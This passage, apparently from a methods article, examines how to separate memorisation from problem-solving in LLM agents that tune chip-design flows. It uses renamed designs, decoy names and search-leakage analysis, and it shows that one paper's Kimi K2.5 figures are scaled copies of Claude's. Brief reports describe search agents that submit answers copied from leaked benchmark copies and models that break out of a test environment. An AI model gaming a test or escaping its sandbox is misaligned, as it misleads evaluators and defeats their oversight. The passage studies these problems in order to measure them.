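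| Name given to the `fastmul` circuit | First batch if the agent recalls settings | First batch if it only knows about multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| `fastmul` | 61% | 55% |
| `opal_mult` | 55% | 55% |
| `boothmul` (decoy) | 49% | 55% |

A shift towards 48% under the decoy name would be hard to explain except by recall of `boothmul`, because both names mean "multiplier" and general knowledge gives no reason for the change. The decoy name should therefore come from a design of the same kind. If the researchers named a multiplier after a processor, general knowledge would mislead the agent, and it would start badly even if it had memorised nothing.

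A wrong name can have a lasting influence. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed disguised code. The paper also cites earlier work in which misleading variable names hurt small code models more than random strings did. In Le and colleagues' tests of larger models, misleading names did less harm than unreadable ones, so the harm depends on the model and the task. A decoy fails if the agent notices that the name is wrong, for instance because the cell count doesn't fit. If the first batch doesn't shift, the agent may still remember `fastmul`, since the decoy has no effect on an agent that knows nothing about `boothmul`.

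### Crossing names with designs

The most complete design is a two-by-two comparison. The researchers take the public circuit and a new, unpublished circuit of the same kind, and run each of them under the public name and under a new name. On the public circuit, the public name can help through both recall and meaning. On the new circuit it still has its meaning, since both are multipliers, but there is nothing to recall that would fit. Subtracting one name effect from the other therefore isolates recall:

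R = (name effect on the public design) − (name effect on the new design)

The invented numbers below are improvements over the default settings.

| Cause of the drop | Design | Public name | New name | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | Public | 14% | 10% | 4 |
| Recall only | New | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Loss of meaning only | Public | 14% | 10% | 4 |
| Loss of meaning only | New | 13% | 9% | 4 |

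If recall is the only cause, R = 4 − 0 = 4 points. If loss of meaning is the only cause, R = 4 − 4 = 0. An ordinary renamed-design test could not distinguish these cases because it covers only the public design, where the numbers are the same in both. The new circuit is also slightly harder to improve in the second case, but this does not affect R because each name effect compares a circuit with itself. If the name effects were 4 points on the public design and 1 on the new circuit, recall would account for 3 points and loss of meaning for 1.

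R can be too large when the public name misleads the agent. Suppose the agent recalls the `fastmul` settings and applies them to the new circuit. These settings hurt the result, so the agent improves the circuit by only 8% under the public name instead of 10%. The name effect on the new circuit is −2, and R = 4 − (−2) = 6, although recall added only 4 points on the public design. Researchers should therefore report both name effects as well as R. A clearly negative effect on the new design is a sign of recall.

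*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) comes close to this design. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but with labels such as `iVar1` in place of the original names. Asjad asked Claude Sonnet 5 to choose descriptive names and scored their similarity to the originals. The test used 25 textbook functions, which the model had probably seen, and 20 unpublished functions that Asjad wrote for the study. The model received each function in two versions, one with the labels intact and one with them scrambled so that it could not follow a variable from one line to the next.

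Scrambling changed the score by less than 0.01 on both sets, where the useful range is about 0.17 to 0.20 wide. R is −0.007, with a margin of error of roughly 0.06, and a Gemini model gave much the same result. These results show no sign that the labels triggered recall, but the test could have missed an effect of up to about a third of the useful range. The model may also have recognised the textbook functions from their loops and arithmetic, which scrambling did not change. Its names for those functions scored 0.110 above chance, compared with 0.072 for the new ones. Recall could explain that difference, but textbook functions may also have more predictable names.

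Several of Asjad's precautions would carry over to chip design. The new functions matched the textbook ones in size, number of loops and other measures of difficulty. Asjad also measured whether scrambling had broken the links between variables, after an earlier method had left all of them intact. The study also shows how small samples can mislead. With 12 textbook functions, the type hints in the labels seemed to improve the score by 0.054, a statistically significant effect, but with all 25 the effect was −0.005.

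The two-by-two comparison takes four times as many searches as a two-cell comparison to detect an effect of the same size. R depends on four averages instead of two, which doubles the searches needed in each cell, and there are twice as many cells. With a run-to-run spread of 0.4%, detecting a 1% effect takes about 5 searches per cell, or 20 in all. With a spread of 1.7%, it takes about 91 per cell, or 364 in all. It would be better to divide those searches among several pairs of circuits, because one new circuit may be unusual in a way that affects the result.

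## What can the agent look up while it runs?

Renaming a circuit removes the most obvious search term, but an agent may still find the answer while it runs, even if it hasn't memorised it. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) call it "acquired" contamination when a model obtains answers during the test, and they treat it as a property of the individual run. The benchmark's publisher can't rule it out in advance, because it depends on which tools a later tester gives the agent and what the agent opens.

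The agent can find answers in logs and leftover files, in the history of a code repository, or on the web.

### Logs and leftover files

The most useful thing an agent could find on the machine is the results of an earlier experiment on the same circuit, because it could copy the best settings. Notes about other circuits also help, but much less. *StateTune* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tunes commercial chip-design tools and keeps a memory of rules it has learned. Some runs on a JPEG circuit started with rules from earlier runs on AES and IBEX. In less than two hours, they passed a quality level that runs with an empty memory barely reached in 48 hours. The final gain was only about 2%, based on two runs of each kind. Rules like these work whatever the circuit is called, so a renamed-design test would not detect their use.

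Installed software can also contain clues. The coding-tool company Cursor describes a software task whose test environment included a version of the program built after the bug was fixed. A model that notices this can infer that a fix exists, and probably that the task comes from a public project.

### The history of a repository

Programmers usually keep code in a repository, which stores every earlier version of every file. SWE-bench, a widely used software benchmark, gives an agent a public project as it stood before a known bug was fixed, and the agent has to fix that bug. If the copy also contains the project's later history, the real fix is already on the machine.

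This happened with SWE-bench, whose maintainers explained in 2025 that their code for removing the later history had missed some of it, and that they had patched the problem. SWE-Bench-Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, had a similar leak. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the history in its public environments raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. That is well outside the margin of error, which is about 1.6 percentage points for a score from five runs on 731 tasks.

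If researchers rename `fastmul` to `blk7` inside a repository, its history still contains all the old names. OpenROAD's flow is a public repository, and Ghose and colleagues used one fixed version of it. A complete copy of that repository might also contain later, better-tuned configuration files for the test circuits. Researchers can easily avoid both problems by exporting the files of a single version into a new folder with no history.

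### ORFS-agent with search switched on

The journal version of the ORFS-agent paper adds two search tools, one for the web and one for records of scholarly papers. Ghose and colleagues limited the number of searches per round and passed only short extracts to the model. They ran the agent with and without these tools on all six combinations of circuit and technology, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Kimi K2.5 as the backend model.

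Both models found the ORFS-agent paper and public configuration files for the flow's designs. They ran all their searches in the first eight rounds (200 flow runs).

The score here is half of F, so the default layout scores 1 and lower is better. The averages are geometric means over the six combinations, and they are almost the same for both models.

| Flow runs | Without search | With search | Change |
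|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.864 | 0.861 | about 0.35% better |
| 600 | 0.855 | 0.860 | about 0.6% worse |

The two models' changes match so closely on each circuit that they should count as one result, not two.

The early gain came from four of the six combinations of design and technology. With Sonnet 4.6, search improved the 200-run score by 0.4% to 0.6% on IBEX and JPEG in both SKY130HD and ASAP7. AES got slightly worse in SKY130HD. Ghose and colleagues count five improvements out of six because they include AES in ASAP7, where wirelength fell from 71,291 to 71,289 micrometres and the clock period did not change.

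Both changes are small enough for noise to matter. If each average rests on one run per combination and the run-to-run spread is s, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(2/6).

With a spread of 0.4%, the most favourable measured on IBEX, the standard error is about 0.23%. The early gain is then 1.5 standard errors and the later loss about 2.5. With a spread of 1.7%, neither would stand out. The later loss has some extra support because all six combinations got worse, which would happen by chance only about one time in 64.

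Ghose and colleagues list scores for IBEX in ASAP7 after 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 rounds, which should show when search stops helping, but most of these numbers can't be separate measurements. For both models, with and without search, the wirelengths and clock periods for 20 and 25 rounds lie exactly on a straight line between those for 15 and 30. The values for 5 rounds are exactly halfway between the default layout and the 10-round result, and the 15-round values are the results of the four-parameter runs. The only remaining results for twelve parameters are those at 10 and 30 rounds (200 and 600 flow runs), and the searching had already ended by 200 runs.

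### Was it leakage?

Ghose and colleagues do not regard the agent finding their own paper as data leakage. They say the agent still based its decisions on measurements from the current run and on tool outputs, not on older text.

This reason is weak. The search results were themselves tool outputs, and Ghose and colleagues credit search with helping the models find useful parameter ranges sooner. If text changed where an agent looked, it affected the agent's decisions. Finding the configuration files and the paper was leakage because test material reached the model.

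The evidence on whether search raised the scores favours Ghose and colleagues. When told to minimise only wirelength on IBEX in ASAP7, the agent with Sonnet 4.6 reached 95,370 micrometres after 200 flow runs with search and 96,145 without it. The difference was about 0.8%, as it was with Kimi K2.5. A gain that small gives no sign that the agent copied a much better solution, but it doesn't rule out a little help from benchmark material.

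The configuration files probably added little, at least for the circuit under test, because the agent already edits that circuit's configuration file. A newer public version with better defaults would help the agent more. Ghose and colleagues stored the raw search results, so they could check, without rerunning the flow, which settings the agent received.

A better experiment would add a third condition, with search on but the paper and the flow's design folders blocked. If the early gain remained, it would have come from documentation, which any engineer may read; otherwise, it would have come from benchmark material.

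The loss at 600 flow runs is harder to explain. Between 200 and 600 flow runs, the average score improved by 0.009 without search but by only about 0.001 with it. Ghose and colleagues suggest that later search text mostly used up the model's limited context, but by their own account the last search came only a third of the way through the rounds. It seems more likely that the early results steered the agent towards commonly documented settings and it then explored too little. They warn elsewhere that search can give too much weight to sources that are merely easy to find. If this is what happened, leaked material can lower a final score, and a score that doesn't rise with search doesn't rule out a leak.

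Ghose and colleagues do not report any run with a renamed design and search switched on. The agent builds its queries from the design name, the technology and the objective. Searching for the new name, `obfs`, would find nothing useful, but a search for ASAP7 tuning could still lead to pages about IBEX.

### Why StateTune lost so much more

In *StateTune*, removing document retrieval cut the main quality measure by 46%, from 10.10 to 5.44 million. The changes in ORFS-agent were less than 1%, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

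The agent in *StateTune* retrieves documentation for the design tools. This is mostly general engineering knowledge, so removing it provides little evidence about leakage, although Li and colleagues mention that the documents also include some design-specific advice. The tools are commercial products from Cadence, which the language models may know less well than the open-source OpenROAD. *StateTune* also uses different models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

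The quality measures are not comparable either. Li and colleagues use hypervolume, which takes the best trade-offs the agent found between timing, area and power and measures the volume between them and a fixed, poor reference point. Losses on the three measurements multiply. In the simplest case, with a single best layout, losing 19% of the margin over the reference point on each measurement gives

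1 − 0.81³ ≈ 0.47,

which is about the loss they report. The margin is also much smaller than the measurement itself. If the layout's area is 10% below the reference, losing 19% of that margin makes the area only about 2% larger.

The 46% also comes from one circuit, JPEG in ASAP7, run with a small budget of 48 hours on one thread. In three repeats with a larger budget, the results for this circuit had a spread of 15% of the average, compared with less than 7% for each of the other five test cases. A fall of 46% is probably too large to be noise alone, but its size is very uncertain.

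Retrieval isn't enough on its own. When Li and colleagues rebuilt an earlier agent, CROP, with the same retrieval system, it did worse than random search on this circuit. Removing retrieval from an agent designed around it may therefore hurt performance more than adding retrieval to an agent such as ORFS-agent would improve it.

### Finding the answers on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied search agents that find a benchmark online while answering its questions. They gave three agents from the company Perplexity the questions from three public benchmarks and recorded every source the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert questions, the sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The share was about 1% for SimpleQA and between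 2% and 4% for GPQA. In some cases an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copy, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

The agents did better on the affected questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence because it compares accuracy on the same questions with and without access to the site. On GPQA, accuracy had seemed no higher on the affected questions, and only the blocked run revealed an effect for one of the agents.

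The effect on the whole benchmark is small. If the 15% is in percentage points, the leak added about

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

to the score on Humanity's Last Exam. That could still decide a close ranking, and it is probably too low as an estimate of all search leakage. Han and colleagues recognised copies only by the benchmark's name in a Hugging Face address, so they missed copies on other sites. Scores also fell when they limited searches to pages from before the benchmark's release. Some of the later pages may have contained copied answers, but others may have contained ordinary new knowledge, and the date filter was incomplete.

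Software benchmarks can be far more exposed to lookup than chip tuning. Cursor found that one leading model had located the published fix on the web in more than half of the runs examined, and in the repository's history in about a tenth. The difference makes sense because an exact copy of a bug fix works, whereas copied chip settings help only if the technology and the objective match.

A search can also help without returning an answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak: links that reveal the benchmark's name, pages that give the context of a question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. For IBEX, these would be a link to the ORFS-agent paper, a page that describes the circuit and its usual parameter ranges, and a table of winning settings. A filter that looks only for the winning settings would miss the first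 two.

Cutting off the network usually closes this route, but doesn't guarantee it. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of a test environment, although accounts differ on whether they reached the answers that way.

### Published transcripts

Outsiders can check for lookups only if they can read the agent's transcript, which records its queries, the pages it opened and what it did next. Such checks are rare. Of 21 documents in which the tested system could have looked something up, Angulo and colleagues found only one that fully reported how the testers had controlled for lookups. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed on this point, so the count is rough.

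Publishing transcripts creates a new leak, however. A full transcript of a tuning run contains the circuit's name, hundreds of settings and the result of each, which makes it more useful to a later agent than the original configuration file. Renaming doesn't help much if the authors also explain, as they normally would, that `obfs` is IBEX. Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread a benchmark beyond its original source. They still recommend releasing transcripts and released their own, though they blacked out the answers in the examples they printed.

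**Encryption** can keep published transcripts out of search results and most training data. Researchers post the password beside the encrypted file, so any human reader can still open it. But Han and colleagues expect more capable agents to get past simple encryption, and it also fails as soon as one reader posts a plain copy. Han and colleagues found that a weaker safeguard had already failed in this way, because some people had re-posted benchmarks without the marker strings that let developers exclude them from training data.

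Delayed release avoids this for as long as the delay lasts. A chip-design team could publish its scores and the number of searches immediately, give the full transcripts to a few reviewers, and release the settings only when it no longer uses the circuit as a test. Until then, everyone else has to trust the reviewers. Delay makes sense mainly for new circuits, because good settings for IBEX are already public.

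### What a log restriction can show

The log restriction in the ORFS-agent test only partly blocked one of these routes. It did not cover the numbers in the logs, and it would not prevent a web search.

The restriction's effect on the results is unknown, because Ghose and colleagues introduced it together with the new name. They compared IBEX under its own name without the restriction to `obfs` with the restriction. The scores were similar, which could mean that neither change mattered. But the restriction might also have lowered the score by keeping useful information from the agent while the new name raised it, or the reverse.

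Separating the two changes takes four sets of runs. In this invented example, the figures are improvements over the default settings.

| Name | Full logs | Restricted logs | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fastmul` | 14% | 13% | 1 point |
| `blk7` | 13% | 10% | 3 points |

The public name already identifies the circuit, so under that name the restriction can only remove ordinary information, which here lowers the agent's score by 1 point. Under the new name, the restriction lowers the score by 3 points. The extra 2 points estimate how much the old names in the logs raised the agent's score. If the renaming had been complete, the logs would contain no old names, and the restriction should lower both scores by about the same amount.

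If the restriction is a rule inside the search tool, the tool can log each search it blocks. Researchers can check this log first, since that takes less work than rerunning the agent without the rule. A run with no blocked searches would have gone the same way without the rule, as long as nobody had told the agent about it. If the restriction is only an instruction in the prompt, the agent may have attempted no forbidden searches because it was obeying, so the researchers would need to run it again without the instruction.

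## How should differences between models be read?

In a renamed-design test, removing the public name lowers some models' scores more than others'. The model with the largest drop did not necessarily memorise the most, because the drop also depends on how well each model works without recall, how much it relies on meaningful names, how easily it recognises a renamed task, and how far its score can fall.

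The comparison can be misleading, as some language puzzles show. For *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, where school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They removed each language's name and swapped its letters in a way that kept the patterns intact, so the same reasoning still led to the answer. This kind of renaming stops a model that knows Finnish from recognising the words.

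Khouja and colleagues also obtained five puzzles from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each score is the share of answers that were exactly correct.

| Model | Original spelling | Altered spelling | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
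| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The two Claude models started with equal scores and the older one's score fell twice as much, although neither had memorised the puzzles. Five puzzles are too few to measure that difference well. But all four models' scores fell, so a drop can occur without any memorised answers.

### Why the drops differ

A model that remembers more of the benchmark can appear less contaminated if it is better at recognising renamed designs. Suppose recall adds 4 points to the scores of two models. If one recognises the renamed circuit in 20% of its runs and the other in 80%, renaming lowers their scores by 3.2 and 0.8 points respectively, although both remember the circuit equally well.

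Models trained later may have learned settings from the ORFS-agent paper, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have seen, so a name effect that appeared only in those models would suggest recall. But later models are usually also more capable, which tends to shrink the drop and could cancel out any increase caused by recall.

A newer model may also have been trained on the renamed tasks. In the first version of *LingOly-TOO*, the researchers trained two small Llama models on some altered spellings and tested them on different alterations of the same questions. Scores rose by 0.32 and 0.38, mostly on answers that the new spelling left unchanged. On answers that did change, they rose by only 0.06 and 0.17. Still, a model trained on one renamed version has an advantage on the next, so a smaller drop in its score after renaming would partly reflect more exposure to the benchmark.

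New names, such as random strings, may also be easier for some models than others, because each model family splits text into short pieces, called tokens, in its own way. Khouja and colleagues checked whether this explained the drop in score for Aya 23, a multilingual model. When they forced it to read the words letter by letter, its score on the altered puzzles fell further, from 0.050 to 0.035. This is some evidence that the splitting wasn't the main cause, but it comes from one weak model.

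### Subtracting one name effect from another

To compare models A and B, researchers can subtract their name effects:

D = N(A) − N(B)

Each name effect is itself a difference between two averages, so D depends on four averages. Their random errors don't cancel when the averages are subtracted. If the searches are independent, the variances add:

Var(D) = [s²(A, public) + s²(A, new) + s²(B, public) + s²(B, new)]/n

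Here s is the run-to-run spread in each condition and n is the number of searches in each. If all four spreads are equal, the standard error of D is

2s/√n.

With one search per condition and the 1.7% spread of the four-parameter IBEX runs, the difference between models has a standard error of 3.4%, so its 95% interval extends almost 7% either way. With the 0.4% spread of the twelve-parameter runs, the interval extends about 1.6% either way. Detecting a 1% difference takes about 5 searches per condition at the smaller spread and 91 at the larger, the same as for the two-by-two comparison of names and designs. The spread has to be measured for each model, because one may search more erratically than another.

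Testing each model separately and then comparing the verdicts is a common mistake. Suppose model A has a name effect of 2.0 points and model B has one of 1.0, each with a standard error of 0.9. Only A's effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects, D, is 1.0 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so the data are quite compatible with equal effects.

A ceiling on improvement causes a different problem, which more runs can't fix. In this invented example, no settings can improve the `fastmul` circuit by more than 14%, and both models have memorised settings that reach 14%. Without recall, model A finds settings that improve it by 9%, while model B, which is better at engineering, reaches 13.5%.

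| Model | Public name | New name | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 9% | 5 points |
| B | 14% | 13.5% | 0.5 points |

D is 4.5 points, although both models memorised the same thing. The public name helped B less because B had almost no room left to improve.

One remedy is to divide each name effect by the gap between the model's score under the new name and the ceiling. That gives 5/5 for A and 0.5/0.5 for B, or 100% for both, which correctly shows that recall took each model to the ceiling. But nobody knows the ceiling for a real circuit, and dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise. If B's name effect were off by 0.4 points, its share would be 20% or 180%. It is usually better to compare the models in the early rounds, when both still have room to improve, or to count how many flow runs each needs to reach a fixed score.

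Neither remedy separates recall from reliance on meaningful names. For that, each model needs the two-by-two comparison with a new, unpublished circuit, which gives R, the part of the name effect due to recall. The fair comparison between models is then

R(A) − R(B).

Comparing memorisation between models takes eight conditions, so the variance of the estimated difference has eight terms. Detecting a 1% difference takes about 10 searches per condition, or 80 in total, when the spread is 0.4%. When the spread is 1.7%, it takes about 1,450 in total, so few teams will be able to rank models by memorisation on a noisy design task.

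### Renamed planning problems

Researchers have long used planning puzzles for such tests. The model receives formal rules that define the objects, the possible actions and the goal, and must return a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known early version, kept the rules of a block-stacking puzzle but replaced the names of its actions with unrelated words. Early language models failed almost completely on renamed puzzles, which many researchers took as a sign that the models could not really plan.

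Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle, then made a second version that replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects with random strings. Their tasks are also harder. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, a widely used earlier collection. Each model got one attempt per task, and a program checked every plan.

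| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, random names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none possible |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Conventional planning programs ignore the meaning of names, so renaming doesn't affect them. The best of them solved 234 tasks in either version.

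The tasks were new, so the models had no memorised solutions to lose. Yet GPT-5 lost 53 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14, so D is 39 tasks, which is too large to be chance. The standard error of a drop is roughly the square root of the number of tasks whose outcome changed. At least 53 changed for GPT-5 and at least 22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 18 tasks in seven kinds of puzzle and gained 4 in the eighth. The standard error of D is therefore at least √75, or about 9 tasks. Even if twice as many outcomes had changed, D would be more than three standard errors from zero.

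The models could have memorised the kind of puzzle and the usual strategy for solving it. Any other difference between them must come from how well they reason without helpful names. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the cleanest comparison because they solved almost the same number of tasks under the original names. Without those names, DeepSeek-R1 lost more than three times as large a share of its solved tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

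Whether the drop shrinks as models improve depends on whether it is measured in tasks or as a share of the tasks solved. Across the three GPT models, it grew from 0 to 20 to 53 tasks, because the weaker models solved so few to begin with. As a share of the tasks solved, it fell from 100% for GPT-4.1 to 26% for GPT-5. In the Gemini family, the share rose from 12% to 13% and then fell to 6%. The proportional drop generally gets smaller as models improve, but not with every new model.

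Better re-identification could also produce this trend. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed tasks and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. With renaming, it solved 7 fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognised puzzles and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition had protected its score, the drop should have been smaller on the recognised puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that recall of familiar puzzles does not fully explain the model's ability. The numbers are small, though, and the recognised group combines a loss of 7 on one puzzle with a gain of 4 on another.

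Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The small drop in its score therefore understates how much the names had helped, and a tighter limit would probably have made the drop larger. Researchers comparing models should report the amount of reasoning, or in chip design the number of flow runs, alongside the scores.

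*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) used the formal rules of 35 games to test how well several models could work out a game's state several moves ahead, and found only a mild drop in performance after renaming. Performance fell most when the new names were ordinary dictionary words rather than random strings or placeholders such as `term1`, apparently because the words' everyday meanings conflicted with the rules. A ranking of models by how much renaming affects them could therefore depend on the kind of replacement, so every model in a comparison should get the same kind.

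### How much people lose

Khouja and colleagues also measured how much altered spelling lowers the scores of people who have no memory of the puzzles. They recruited 172 people who spoke only English and gave each of them one of six fairly easy puzzles, in either the original or an altered spelling. The average score was 0.22 with the original spelling and 0.16 with the altered one. The difference was 5.8 percentage points after adjusting for which puzzle each person received.

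Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also lost 5.8 points on these six puzzles. The average score across all the models fell further, from 0.45 to 0.37. So the reasoning models lost no more than people who had never known the languages, and unfamiliar spelling alone might explain their drop. But the human figure is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.059 implies a 95% interval from about zero to 12 points. The comparison also changes if each drop is measured as a share of the original score, since people lost about a quarter and the models less than a fifth.

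On the full benchmark, the best score fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. The drops were largest for languages with many speakers. On one Finnish and one Japanese puzzle, the models lost 0.59 on average, because a model that knows Finnish can translate the sentences without working out any rules. When Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly and could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. This reflects knowledge of a language rather than memory of a test item, so a model that loses more on these puzzles may simply know more languages.

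The results also varied between alterations of the same puzzle. GPT-5 averaged 0.48, but only 0.29 when counting just the worst of up to six versions of each question. A few alterations raised scores. If each circuit gets only one new name, a model might do badly just because that name confused it. It is safer to use several new names and give the same ones to every model.

### A second provider as a control

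Comparing Claude with a model from another provider can help test whether Anthropic trained Claude on other users' tuning logs. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5, does not see what people send to Anthropic. If Claude tuned IBEX better under its public name and Kimi did not, private user data would be one possible explanation. If the public name helped both models by a similar amount, a shared public source would be more likely.

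The control can't rule out memorisation from public sources, because both companies train on the public web and both models could have learned the same tutorial or configuration files. Developers also sometimes train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. If Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's answers, some of what Claude had memorised could have passed to Kimi without Moonshot ever seeing Anthropic's user data. The ORFS-agent paper does not address this possibility.

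Kimi K2.5 was released after the ORFS-agent paper and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it, so a difference between the two models could come from either the provider or the release date. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be a better match for Kimi K2.5 because it was also released after the paper.

Researchers also have to check that the agent works equally well with both models. Ghose and colleagues wrote an adapter for Kimi because its interface handles some settings differently, and they note that a badly formatted answer can stall a round. Such problems cancel out of the name effect unless they occur more often under one name, so failed rounds are worth counting separately for each name.

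### The Kimi K2.5 columns

The journal version of the ORFS-agent paper only appears to provide this control. Its tables for the renamed circuit, `obfs`, list figures for Kimi K2.5 next to those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet "to enable direct cross-model comparison", but the Kimi figures are the Claude figures multiplied by a constant.

The constant is the ratio of the two models' main wirelength results on IBEX under its public name. With four parameters, the wirelengths were 106,806 micrometres for Kimi and 114,576 for Claude. With twelve, they were 99,673 and 102,205. The table shows the calculation for the renamed circuit after 30 rounds.

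| Setting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, WL on `obfs` | Ratio of main results | Product | Kimi K2.5, published WL on `obfs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parameters, no tools | 112,645 | 0.93218 | 105,006 | 105,006 |
| 12 parameters, with tools | 103,244 | 0.97523 | 100,686 | 100,686 |

The same calculation gives all twelve Kimi wirelengths for `obfs` to the nearest micrometre. It also works for the effective clock period, with ratios of 1,248/1,287 and 1,178/1,260. For example, Claude's 1,311 picoseconds after 5 rounds with four parameters becomes 1,271, as published.

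Separate runs would not produce these twelve matches. Wirelength had a standard deviation of about 1,400 micrometres across the ten repeats with Claude that used twelve parameters, so fewer than one new run in 3,000 would match any given whole number.

The layouts' other measurements support this. After 5, 10 and 30 rounds, the area, cell count and power are identical for the two models in both settings, even though Kimi's wires are supposedly up to 7% shorter. By comparison, no two of Claude's twenty repeats on IBEX, ten in each setting, had the same cell count.

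The same pattern appears outside the renaming test. A table that the paper describes as twenty independent runs on IBEX lists five ranked results for each of six measurements. After rounding, each of the thirty Kimi values equals the matching Claude value times the corresponding ratio.

The search experiment has a different regularity, this time between Kimi and Sonnet 4.6. When the agent minimised wirelength on IBEX in SKY130HD, search changed the result after 200 flow runs as follows:

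| Model | WL without search | WL with search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 630,094 | 625,960 | −4,134 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 630,173 | 626,039 | −4,134 |

The two models' wirelength changes agree to within 1 micrometre in all eighteen cases (six combinations of circuit and technology, under three objectives).

The Kimi columns are therefore not independent evidence. Multiplying every Claude result by the same number does not change the percentage differences between them. On `obfs`, the twelve-parameter wirelength after 30 rounds is 1.02% longer than the main result for both models, so the difference between their name effects is zero by construction. A reader who mistook the columns for new runs would think that a second provider had confirmed the Claude result almost perfectly.

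The main Kimi results are surprisingly close to those of Sonnet 4.6, though they don't follow such a simple rule. In all eighteen runs that minimised only wirelength, the two models finished within 0.35% of each other. By comparison, the twenty Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with that objective on IBEX imply a spread of nearly 2%. This closeness is much weaker evidence of a problem than the exact ratios, because newer models may search more consistently.

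The paper does not explain these patterns. The run logs would establish their cause, since Ghose and colleagues record the model identifier, prompts, tool calls and random seeds. Logs of separate Kimi runs on `obfs` would show which settings the model proposed and what each flow run produced. Until those logs are available, the renaming test covers only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The missing test for Sonnet 4.6

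The lack of a renaming test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 matters because the journal version's strongest results come from the newer models. On a scale where the default layout scores 1, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.855, compared with 0.878 for OR-AutoTuner and 0.890 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't fill that gap. The agent's losses to OR-AutoTuner with that model were indirect evidence against a strong memory of IBEX, but this argument doesn't apply to Sonnet 4.6, which beat OR-AutoTuner on IBEX in ASAP7 with twelve parameters. Sonnet 4.6 reached a combined score, F, of 1.731 (lower is better), against 1.751 for OR-AutoTuner and 1.812 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also used fewer flow runs than OR-AutoTuner.

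Better reasoning could easily explain the improvement, but so could memory of the public configuration files or the first ORFS-agent paper. The published results don't separate these explanations. The lead over OR-AutoTuner on this circuit is about 1.1%, so even a 1% gain from recognising the circuit's name would account for nearly all of it.

Comparing Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 with five searches per model under each name would take 20 searches. At the paper's limit of 30 minutes per round, they would take about ten days on one machine like the researchers'. If the newer models vary as little from run to run as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its ten twelve-parameter repeats, 20 searches would be enough to detect a 1% difference between the two models in the effect of the name.

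## Which other tests separate recall from problem-solving?

A renamed-design test can't detect recall if the model recognises the circuit without its name, and it needs many full searches to detect a small effect. Decoy names and the two-by-two comparison of names and designs solve some of its problems, but they also rely on changing names. Other tests examine the agent's first move, its results on new circuits, what the model can recite, or its reaction to false results.

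### First proposals

Researchers can also test for recall by scoring the settings that an agent proposes before it sees any results. An agent that remembers good settings for `fastmul` can use them in its first batch, while an agent that learns from measurements can only do as well as its general knowledge allows at that point.

This takes much less time than comparing full searches. The 90 searches on IBEX would take about four weeks in full, but less than two days if each stopped after its first batch.

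The first batch needs two comparisons. Random settings from the same ranges show how much the ranges help, since a narrow range in the prompt gives any method a good start. Results on a new circuit of the same kind show how much general knowledge helps. The figures in this invented example are average improvements over the default settings.

| Circuit | Random settings | Agent's first batch | Head start |
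|---|---|---|---|
| `fastmul` | −4% | 5% | 9 points |
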